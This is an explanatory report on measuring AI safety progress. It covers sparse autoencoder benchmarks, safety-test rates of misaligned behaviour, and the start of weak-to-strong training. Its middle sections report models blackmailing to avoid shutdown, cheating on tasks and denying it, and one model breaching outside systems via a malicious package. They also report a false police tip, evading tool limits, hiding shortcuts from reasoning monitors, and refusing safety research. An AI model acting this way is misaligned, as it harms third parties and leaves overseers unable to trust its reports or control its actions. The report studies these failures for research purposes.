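At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that many SAE studies use, each vector has 2,304 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is that models store more concepts than a vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose vector might be the sum of the patterns for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

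An SAE is a small network that tries to split this sum back into its parts.

1. **Encode.** The SAE computes a score for every feature in a large dictionary, which often has 32 times as many features as the vector has numbers. For Gemma 2 2B that makes 73,728 features.
2. **Keep few features.** It sets nearly all the scores to zero, typically leaving between 20 and 200 active.
3. **Decode.** Each feature has a direction. The SAE multiplies the direction of each active feature by its score and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector.

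In the original design, from 2023, the formulas are

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation vector, h is the list of feature scores and x̂ is the reconstruction. The SAE learns the weights W and b, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a constant λ times the sum of the feature scores. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. *L0* is the average number of active features per token.

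An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and working out what they have in common. Early SAEs had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among many others. If the dictionary of features were complete, researchers could see what a model was considering and might notice, for example, that it was planning to deceive a user.

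### How 98 percent can hide a large loss

The simplest score for a reconstruction is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. *Loss recovered* tests whether the SAE has kept the parts that the model needs. Researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activity and measure how well it predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

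L_original is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_ablated is its loss when zeros replace the activity.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12, and ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by 0.2 for models of this type.

| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Training compute for a model equally good at prediction |
|---|---|---|
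| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 32% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 96% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 0.001% |

The percentages stay high because replacing activations with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does far better. The third row is close to a real case. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but with it inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to report the equivalent compute. That requires knowing how that model's loss falls with compute, which outsiders often don't know.

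### The designs of 2024

The penalty in the original design pushes every feature score towards zero, even those that should be high, so the reconstruction comes out too weak. Most of the new designs of 2024 were ways to keep few features active without this shrinkage.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the main designs on the same models and data, so their comparison is the nearest thing SAEs have to RobustBench. The table gives each design's rank among the seven they tested for loss recovered with fewer than 100 active features.

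| Design | Paper | Features that stay active | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2023 | All with a positive score | 7th |
| Gated | April 2024 | All that pass a separate on-off test, which does not affect their strength | 4th |
| TopK | June 2024 | The k highest scores for each token | 2nd |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | All with a score above a learned threshold | 3rd |
| BatchTopK | December 2024 | The highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others | 1st |
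| Matryoshka | December 2024 | As BatchTopK, but with small dictionaries nested inside larger ones | 5th |

The newer designs were mostly better, except for Matryoshka, which had a different aim. P-anneal, a variant of ReLU, came sixth of the seven designs. With between 100 and 500 active features, all the designs except ReLU and P-anneal scored about the same. A progress curve for SAEs therefore depends on the L0 (the number of active features) at which it is drawn, and it rises most when L0 is very low.

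### Bigger dictionaries

Reconstruction also improves with the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a scaling law for the error, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for image classifiers. With n features in the dictionary and k active at a time, the error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

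where an error of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average vector. For k = 32 this simplifies to

L ≈ 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.20

With 16 million features the error is about 0.30, and 0.20 of that would remain however large the dictionary grew. An SAE at this sparsity can therefore explain at most about 80 percent of the variance. Allowing four times as many active features lowers the irreducible error only to 0.18. Gao and colleagues had not expected any irreducible error. They suggest that part of the activity may be noise with no structure for an SAE to find.

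By this formula, halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many features. A bigger SAE also needs more training data, roughly in proportion to n^0.65, so the total computation would rise about a thousandfold. If effort meant only computing power, and A were one divided by the reducible error, r would be about 0.1.

That figure leaves out the return to better ideas, which was probably higher. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the features in a large SAE could be "dead", meaning they never activated. Two changes to the training method cut this to 7 percent in their largest SAE. The advantage of TopK over ReLU also grew with scale. But we have no count of the researchers who worked on SAE designs, so r for those designs remains unknown.

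Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, and that adding features reduces the error less for them. Reconstruction of a fixed model such as Gemma 2 2B can therefore improve for years while the best reconstruction of the newest models gets worse.

### Eight measures instead of one

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still be useless for understanding how the model works. With an infinitely large dictionary, for example, it could give every possible activation vector its own feature and score 100 percent on reconstruction with an L0 of 1. Karvonen and colleagues therefore scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures.

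| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE inserted |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can identify a known concept such as positive sentiment |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover |
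| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact, such as Paris's country, and leave its language alone |
| Unlearning | Whether switching off features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but nothing else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing gender features stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts intact |

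*Absorption* happens because training rewards sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each would need two active features whenever the text mentions a pig. It can use just one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". A researcher using the "mammal" feature to find mentions of mammals would then miss the pigs without knowing it.

Better reconstruction did not reliably improve the other measures. Larger dictionaries, the surest way to improve reconstruction, made absorption worse in every design. The effect was slight only for Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries alongside large ones. The small ones have to reconstruct the activity on their own, so they must keep the general concepts. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on loss recovered at low L0, but with the usual range of 20 to 200 active features they ranked first at avoiding absorption and on RAVEL,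 SCR and TPP.

Some of these results depend on how the SAEs were trained. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The researchers think the earlier ReLU SAEs did well mainly because so many of their features were dead.

### An audit of the measures

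David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, tested six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored one SAE repeatedly to see how much chance affected the result, and followed other SAEs through training to see whether their scores rose. He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features, which let him check how well each SAE's features matched the true ones.

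SCR and TPP failed as measures of SAE quality. When the test removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and at the standard setting it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the same setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs' features matched the true ones.

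The best of the measures was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the original 5. Only 7 of the 34 scores Chanin examined reliably distinguished four variants of the Matryoshka design, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. None of the others separated SAEs as cleanly as plain reconstruction error. This helps explain why researchers kept optimising reconstruction after they knew its faults, since they could at least detect small improvements in it.

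The audit also makes the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs weaker than it seemed in 2025, because two of the measures on which they did best were SCR and TPP. RAVEL's main score passed the tests that Chanin could apply, although he couldn't check it against known features, and he did not audit absorption. Matryoshka SAEs may well still separate concepts better than other designs.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

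Artificial data can also directly test the assumption behind the whole curve, that an SAE which reconstructs activity well from a few features must have found the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made vectors by combining about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200. As in real text, some features were common and most were rare. Four SAE designs each explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

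Real models have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version, the features' directions were random and training could not change them. In a milder version, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start. The handicapped SAEs scored close to the normal ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). This is worrying, but a turn of 37 degrees is enough to give a direction a sizeable component of a real feature, so the SAEs in the milder version may still have learned something about the real features.

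Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more basic problem, which is that an SAE allowed too few active features can reconstruct its input better by learning the wrong ones. They built artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 at a time. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had exactly the right features and the same limit. The trained SAE had lowered its error by mixing concepts that tend to occur together into single features. In a language model, the same effect could add a trace of "not Harry Potter" to a feature for French poetry, because the two rarely appear together.

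This finding undermines the usual way of comparing designs, because below the true L0 a higher reconstruction score can mean worse features, and a perfect SAE would score lower than a flawed one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. The 2024 designs made their clearest gains in the same low range, so some of the rise in the progress curve may come from mixing features more effectively.

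### Features that change from run to run

If SAEs found a model's true features, two training runs should find the same ones. Chanin cites earlier work in which runs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30 percent of their features.

Reconstruction stops improving long before different SAEs learn similar features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the large SAE's after 5 million tokens, but only 2 percent of the features closely matched. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the features of different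 runs were barely more alike than random directions.

A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why this can happen. Suppose that part of the activity lies along a single direction v, with varying strength. An SAE could use v as a feature. It could also use two features that lean away from v on opposite sides:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

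Here u is any direction perpendicular to v, and θ is the angle at which each feature leans away from v. When both features are active with equal scores, their components along u cancel and only v is left, so the reconstruction is perfect. Every choice of u and θ gives another TopK SAE with perfect reconstruction, and two such SAEs can have features that point in almost unrelated directions. The original penalty on feature scores would favour v, because the leaning features need higher scores, but TopK SAEs dropped that penalty.

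Disagreement between runs may matter less than these numbers suggest. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work that found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that do recur across runs. Two SAEs could then represent the same part of the model's activity with different features. That would be good enough for some purposes, but a researcher who finds a "deception" feature in one SAE still can't assume that another SAE will contain it.

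### Google DeepMind's negative results

Without a list of true features to check against, researchers can test whether SAEs help with a practical task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, some of whose members had designed the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, tried this and reported in March 2025 that SAEs did not help. *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's attempt to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team expected SAEs to handle these well because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in the training data.

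The rival method was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activity, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent. This can happen even when the reconstruction score is high, because a concept can matter a lot for safety while accounting for very little of the activity.

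The team paused its basic research on SAEs and said the field had probably invested too much in them. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding why SAEs fail.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a wider range of tasks. It compared SAE-based classifiers with standard ones on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should have favoured SAEs, including very little training data and many wrong labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the paper's two lead researchers, adds that newer SAE designs were not statistically significantly better than older ones. This is the most direct evidence that the gains of 2024 did not carry over. *Takeaways* also describes how promising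 results kept disappearing. When SAE classifiers combined information from all the tokens in a text, they won on 19.6 percent of the datasets, but the figure fell to 8.7 percent once the standard method could do the same.

A reader of that post objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse than a standard classifier in such a test. The model may have no single feature for the concept researchers want to detect, such as whether a news story ran on the front page. A standard classifier can combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE-based one uses only a few features. The objection is a good one, so these tests can't show whether an SAE has found the model's own concepts. They do show that the concepts SAEs find are often not the ones a safety team needs.

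SAEs have also been disappointing for *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to push it towards a concept. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and compared how easy their features were to interpret with how well they steered. When SAEs were compared in pairs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance. Using only the features with the strongest effect on the model's predictions improved steering by half, but the link with interpretability disappeared.

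### SAEs in late 2026

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of the failures involve concepts researchers already had in mind. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for, such as when an auditor wants to learn what is biasing a model. A linear probe can't help there, because someone has to choose the concept and label examples of it first.

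Smith and colleagues largely agree. Using SAEs, they quickly found that harmful and harmless prompts in their own data differed in formatting, which a classifier could have used to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in public datasets, but later found them with simpler methods too. SAEs made the search easier, partly because good software for browsing features already existed. They therefore do help with discovery, but their advantage may be mostly convenience.

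Companies still use SAEs in this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Anthropic's researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying, look for the features that were active, and use those features to monitor other transcripts. Some of the features relate to distress, and others to a model recognising that it is being tested. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, also calls SAEs a core tool and has applied its methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model.

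According to *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers have given up on finding one true technique and now work with many. Research on SAEs continues, but much of it in 2026 has tested their limits, and reconstruction is no longer the main goal.

Discovery, the use with the most support, has no established score, because nobody has a list of what an SAE ought to discover. Anthropic has tried comparing SAEs on two substitute tests. A single conversation can activate millions of features, many of them about punctuation or particular words, so Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on the average activity over a whole turn of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that its features described the turn more fully than ordinary features in 77 percent of cases. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 percent correct compared with 95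 percent for ordinary features. Comparisons like these could become a progress curve for discovery if they were repeated across new designs and models. So far they cover one small model, and the two tests rank the SAEs in opposite orders.

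## Rates of misaligned behaviour in safety tests

These tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does, which is the most direct way to find out whether it behaves well. Of the seven measures, these rates come closest to measuring alignment itself. Unlike jailbreak tests, they don't involve an attacker. The model usually has an ordinary task, and if it misbehaves, it does so without being tricked or pressured by an attacker.

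Researchers count several kinds of misaligned behaviour. A model *cheats*, or "reward hacks", when it takes a shortcut that earns credit without doing the job, for example by altering the program that grades its work. It *schemes* when it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the pilot risk report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic gives *sabotage* a narrower meaning: actions a model takes by itself that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes lesser faults such as flattering the user.

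### How an automated audit produces a score

People can't write and read enough test conversations by hand, so AI models do most of the writing and reading. An automated behavioural audit, such as one run with the open-source tool Petri, has four parts.

1. **Scenario.** Researchers write a short description of a situation. The model might be a coding assistant that learns its employer is about to replace it.
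2. **Auditor.** One AI model acts the scenario out. It writes the standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the tested model uses a tool.
3. **Target.** The tested model responds as it would to a real user, unless it works out that the situation is fake.
4. **Judge.** Another AI model reads the transcript and rates it for traits such as deception or recklessness, often on a scale from 1 to 10.

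For each trait, the score is an average:

score = (1 / (S · n)) · Σₛ Σᵢ J(Tₛᵢ)

S is the number of scenarios, n is the number of runs of each, Tₛᵢ is the transcript of run i of scenario s, and J is the judge's rating. Some tests use a yes or no instead of a rating, so the average is the share of runs with misconduct.

An average score can hide the rare, serious lies that matter most. Suppose one model gets a 1 for deception in 60 runs and a 2 in the other 40, while another gets a 1 in 95 runs and a 9 in the other 5. Both average 1.4, but only the second model ever tells a serious lie.

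The average also depends on which scenarios the researchers thought of. Nobody knows how often real users create situations like these, so there is no natural way to weight them. Adding 50 easy scenarios would improve every model's score. Switching to a better auditor can worsen scores, because it creates more convincing scenarios.

### The record across releases

Anthropic first published a detailed alignment assessment in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its best-known test put a model in a simulated company where it read emails suggesting it would soon be shut down. In one run, the model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of the tested scenarios. Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the company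 blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and says newer models no longer behave this way at all.

The table adds three later comparisons. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises part of the model's system card (the safety report published with a release).

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
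| Blackmail and similar misconduct | Opus 4: up to 96% | Newer models: none |
| Reckless actions, all failures | Opus 4.5: 25.0% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Destructive actions in coding, when testers wrote the start of the response | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

Every row shows an improvement, and some improvements are large. But the rows can't be joined into one curve, because each uses a different test. Mythos Preview, for example, has a rate of 0.8 percent on one test and around 20 percent on another.

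The last row also doesn't fit the trend. Mythos Preview looked much safer than its predecessors, yet Mythos 5, released two months later, caused the most serious incident Anthropic found when it searched its own records. In a hacking exercise, the model had to retrieve secret data from a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

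Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits found no sign of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. It has since added such an exercise, which produced the 80 and 30 percent figures.

A test built around a failure that has already happened is almost bound to show progress, because the failure rate starts high and developers know what to fix. The blackmail series also began this way. After it had improved, Anthropic published new cases in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. A chart of any single test would show a steep fall even as the list of known failures grew.

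There is better evidence that some of the improvement is general. Anthropic's investigators found that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it carry on with the task, a fault they call biased reasoning. They wrote a new test for it, kept the test out of training, and ran it on their released models. The rate of biased reasoning generally fell over time and was lowest in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They also found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training lowered the rate. This is a rare direct link between alignment work and a measured result, but it gives no estimate of r because the work is measured in training exercises rather than researcher-years.

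### Cheating and sabotage in outside tests

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. This result cannot show progress without the rate of cheating, because a model that cheats once in a thousand tasks is counted the same as one that cheats every time. The institute's finding that it could jailbreak every system has the same limitation.

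Self-reports would be the easiest way to measure cheating in everyday use, but given the models' denials, they are evidently unreliable. A false account of finished work need not involve a plan to deceive, since models often write glowing summaries of their work without any sign in their reasoning that they mean to mislead.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, gives rates of misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

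| Model | Share of tests with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. These are all recent models, so the developer seems to matter more than the date, as with jailbreaks. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order at the top could be. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest would need very different repairs from one with a 4 percent chance of cheating in each scenario, though both would score about 4 percent.

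The institute's results on sabotage are more reassuring. In another 2026 study, it tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and confirmed no attempts to undermine safety research. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Refusing lowers the sabotage rate, just as abstaining lowers a hallucination rate, but the research is still not done.

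### Training against scheming

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports another large fall, in an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. The researchers could not measure scheming directly, so they counted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They wrote a set of principles against covert action and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training.

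| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about 30-fold. The training also mostly worked on models that the researchers had first given a hidden goal, although further probing still revealed misbehaviour.

The main doubt concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test of their alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Part of the reported fall could therefore come from models that had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

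A little algebra shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so at a rate u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured rate = u · (1 − a)

If training had changed only how often o3 recognised tests, the share it failed to recognise would have had to shrink in proportion to its measured rate, which fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. Even if o3 had recognised no tests before training, it would have to recognise 97 percent of them afterwards. That would be difficult across 180 environments, so awareness alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though it could easily explain some of it. If o3 recognised none of the tests before training and half of them afterwards, its rate after training in situations it believed were real would be 0.8 percent, twice the published figure.

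Researchers can't establish whether a model recognised a test just by reading its reasoning, because it may recognise the test without writing that down. This is one reason Anthropic's researchers use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to look for signs of recognition inside the model.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. When Anthropic repeated the Mythos 5 exercise in simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, and attacking the fake company harmed no one. Some of the 30 percent may therefore reflect models behaving sensibly in a simulation, and the rate on real systems could be lower.

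In the original incident, Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. It was wrong, and the stated belief looks more like an excuse for the attack than a reason for it. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the middle of the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model became more willing to mention possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs one at a time were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

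Models' awareness that they are being tested lowers the measured rate of misaligned behaviour in tests of scheming and may raise it in tests of hacking, so no single correction would work for both.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Most of these tests depend partly on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A case Google disclosed in October 2026 shows how this can go wrong.

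Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in the company's own tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. They also describe a different training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

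Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

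If those features track the number of shortcuts, the figures can be combined. The table starts from 100 shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | Fourfold |

The model was cheating more, but a monitor that searched its reasoning for telltale words would have shown a 61 percent fall in cheating. Even a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10 percent. Anyone plotting a progress curve from the reasoning would have seen an improvement and probably credited the penalty for it.

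In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that set the penalty, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This comparison makes the cause fairly clear. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

It is one small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Some models may also be better than others at keeping things out of their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet.

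Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the problem is more general. Suppose a model gains G points by breaking a safety rule, loses P points if a monitor notices, and the monitor notices with probability d. Breaking the rule pays whenever

G > d · P

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, it pays if the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four. Training can therefore teach a model to obey the rule, but it can also teach the model to lower d. Whoever reads the monitor's reports sees only

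measured rate = true rate × d

If the true rate of misaligned behaviour doubles from 10 to 20 percent while the share detected falls from 80 to 20 percent, the measured rate drops from 8 to 4 percent. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive.

The argument is about incentives, and a model won't necessarily learn every behaviour that would be rewarded. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in the transcripts of its own training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on. Still, safety tests have this weakness to a greater degree than the other measures in this report, because a model, unlike the images used in AutoAttack, can learn to hide misconduct from the judge that scores it.

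A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody has penalised that reasoning. Anthropic ran a new monitor, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the transcripts of its incidents. It caught all of them except the one with Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught that behaviour.

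### Conduct on real systems

A test rate is useful only if it helps predict how the model behaves when the consequences are real. Evidence on this has started to appear, much of it from test runs that accidentally reached the live internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents.

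One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a routine job, inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the incident unacceptable.

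Audits tend to test dramatic scenarios, such as a model facing shutdown or discovering a crime, but this was a dull task that auditors probably wouldn't have thought to include. Most of the October cases were similar. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as set, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the cases, but accepts that users give models vague tasks every day.

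Calculating a rate of misbehaviour requires counting the occasions on which the model could have misbehaved. That count is hard to get, as Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. By the end of a wider search of 481 million transcripts, the company knew of four incidents involving seven runs. That is about one run in 70 million, but nearly all of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. In monitoring, Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. This figure has the same limitation, so it is hard to compare with the model's rate of 18 to 25 percent in a test designed to provoke destructive actions.

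The best available comparison between simulated and real rates of misaligned behaviour involves Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent) the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The rate in Anthropic's simulation was about 80 percent. This gap does not mean that Mythos 5 behaves better on real systems, because the simulation had no permitted solution, which pushes a persistent model out of bounds, and the two tests count different actions. Testers would need pairs of results like this for several models to find out how well simulated rates predict real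 ones, and each real measurement risks harming someone.

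## Performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training

All the safety tests so far need a person or a program that can tell good behaviour from bad, and this gets harder as AI systems become more capable. Developers align today's models largely by training them to give answers that people rate highly. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody will be able to check whether all of it is safe to run. The ratings will then contain mistakes, and the model may learn to repeat them.

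Researchers can't yet experiment on systems far more capable than people, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. If the large model can learn a task well from the small model's flawed labels, people may be able to train systems more capable than themselves.

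### The experiment and its score

The experiment has three steps.

1. **Make a weak supervisor.** Researchers train a small model on correct labels for a task. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes.
2. **Train a strong student.** They train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. **Find the ceiling.** They train another copy of the large model on correct labels.

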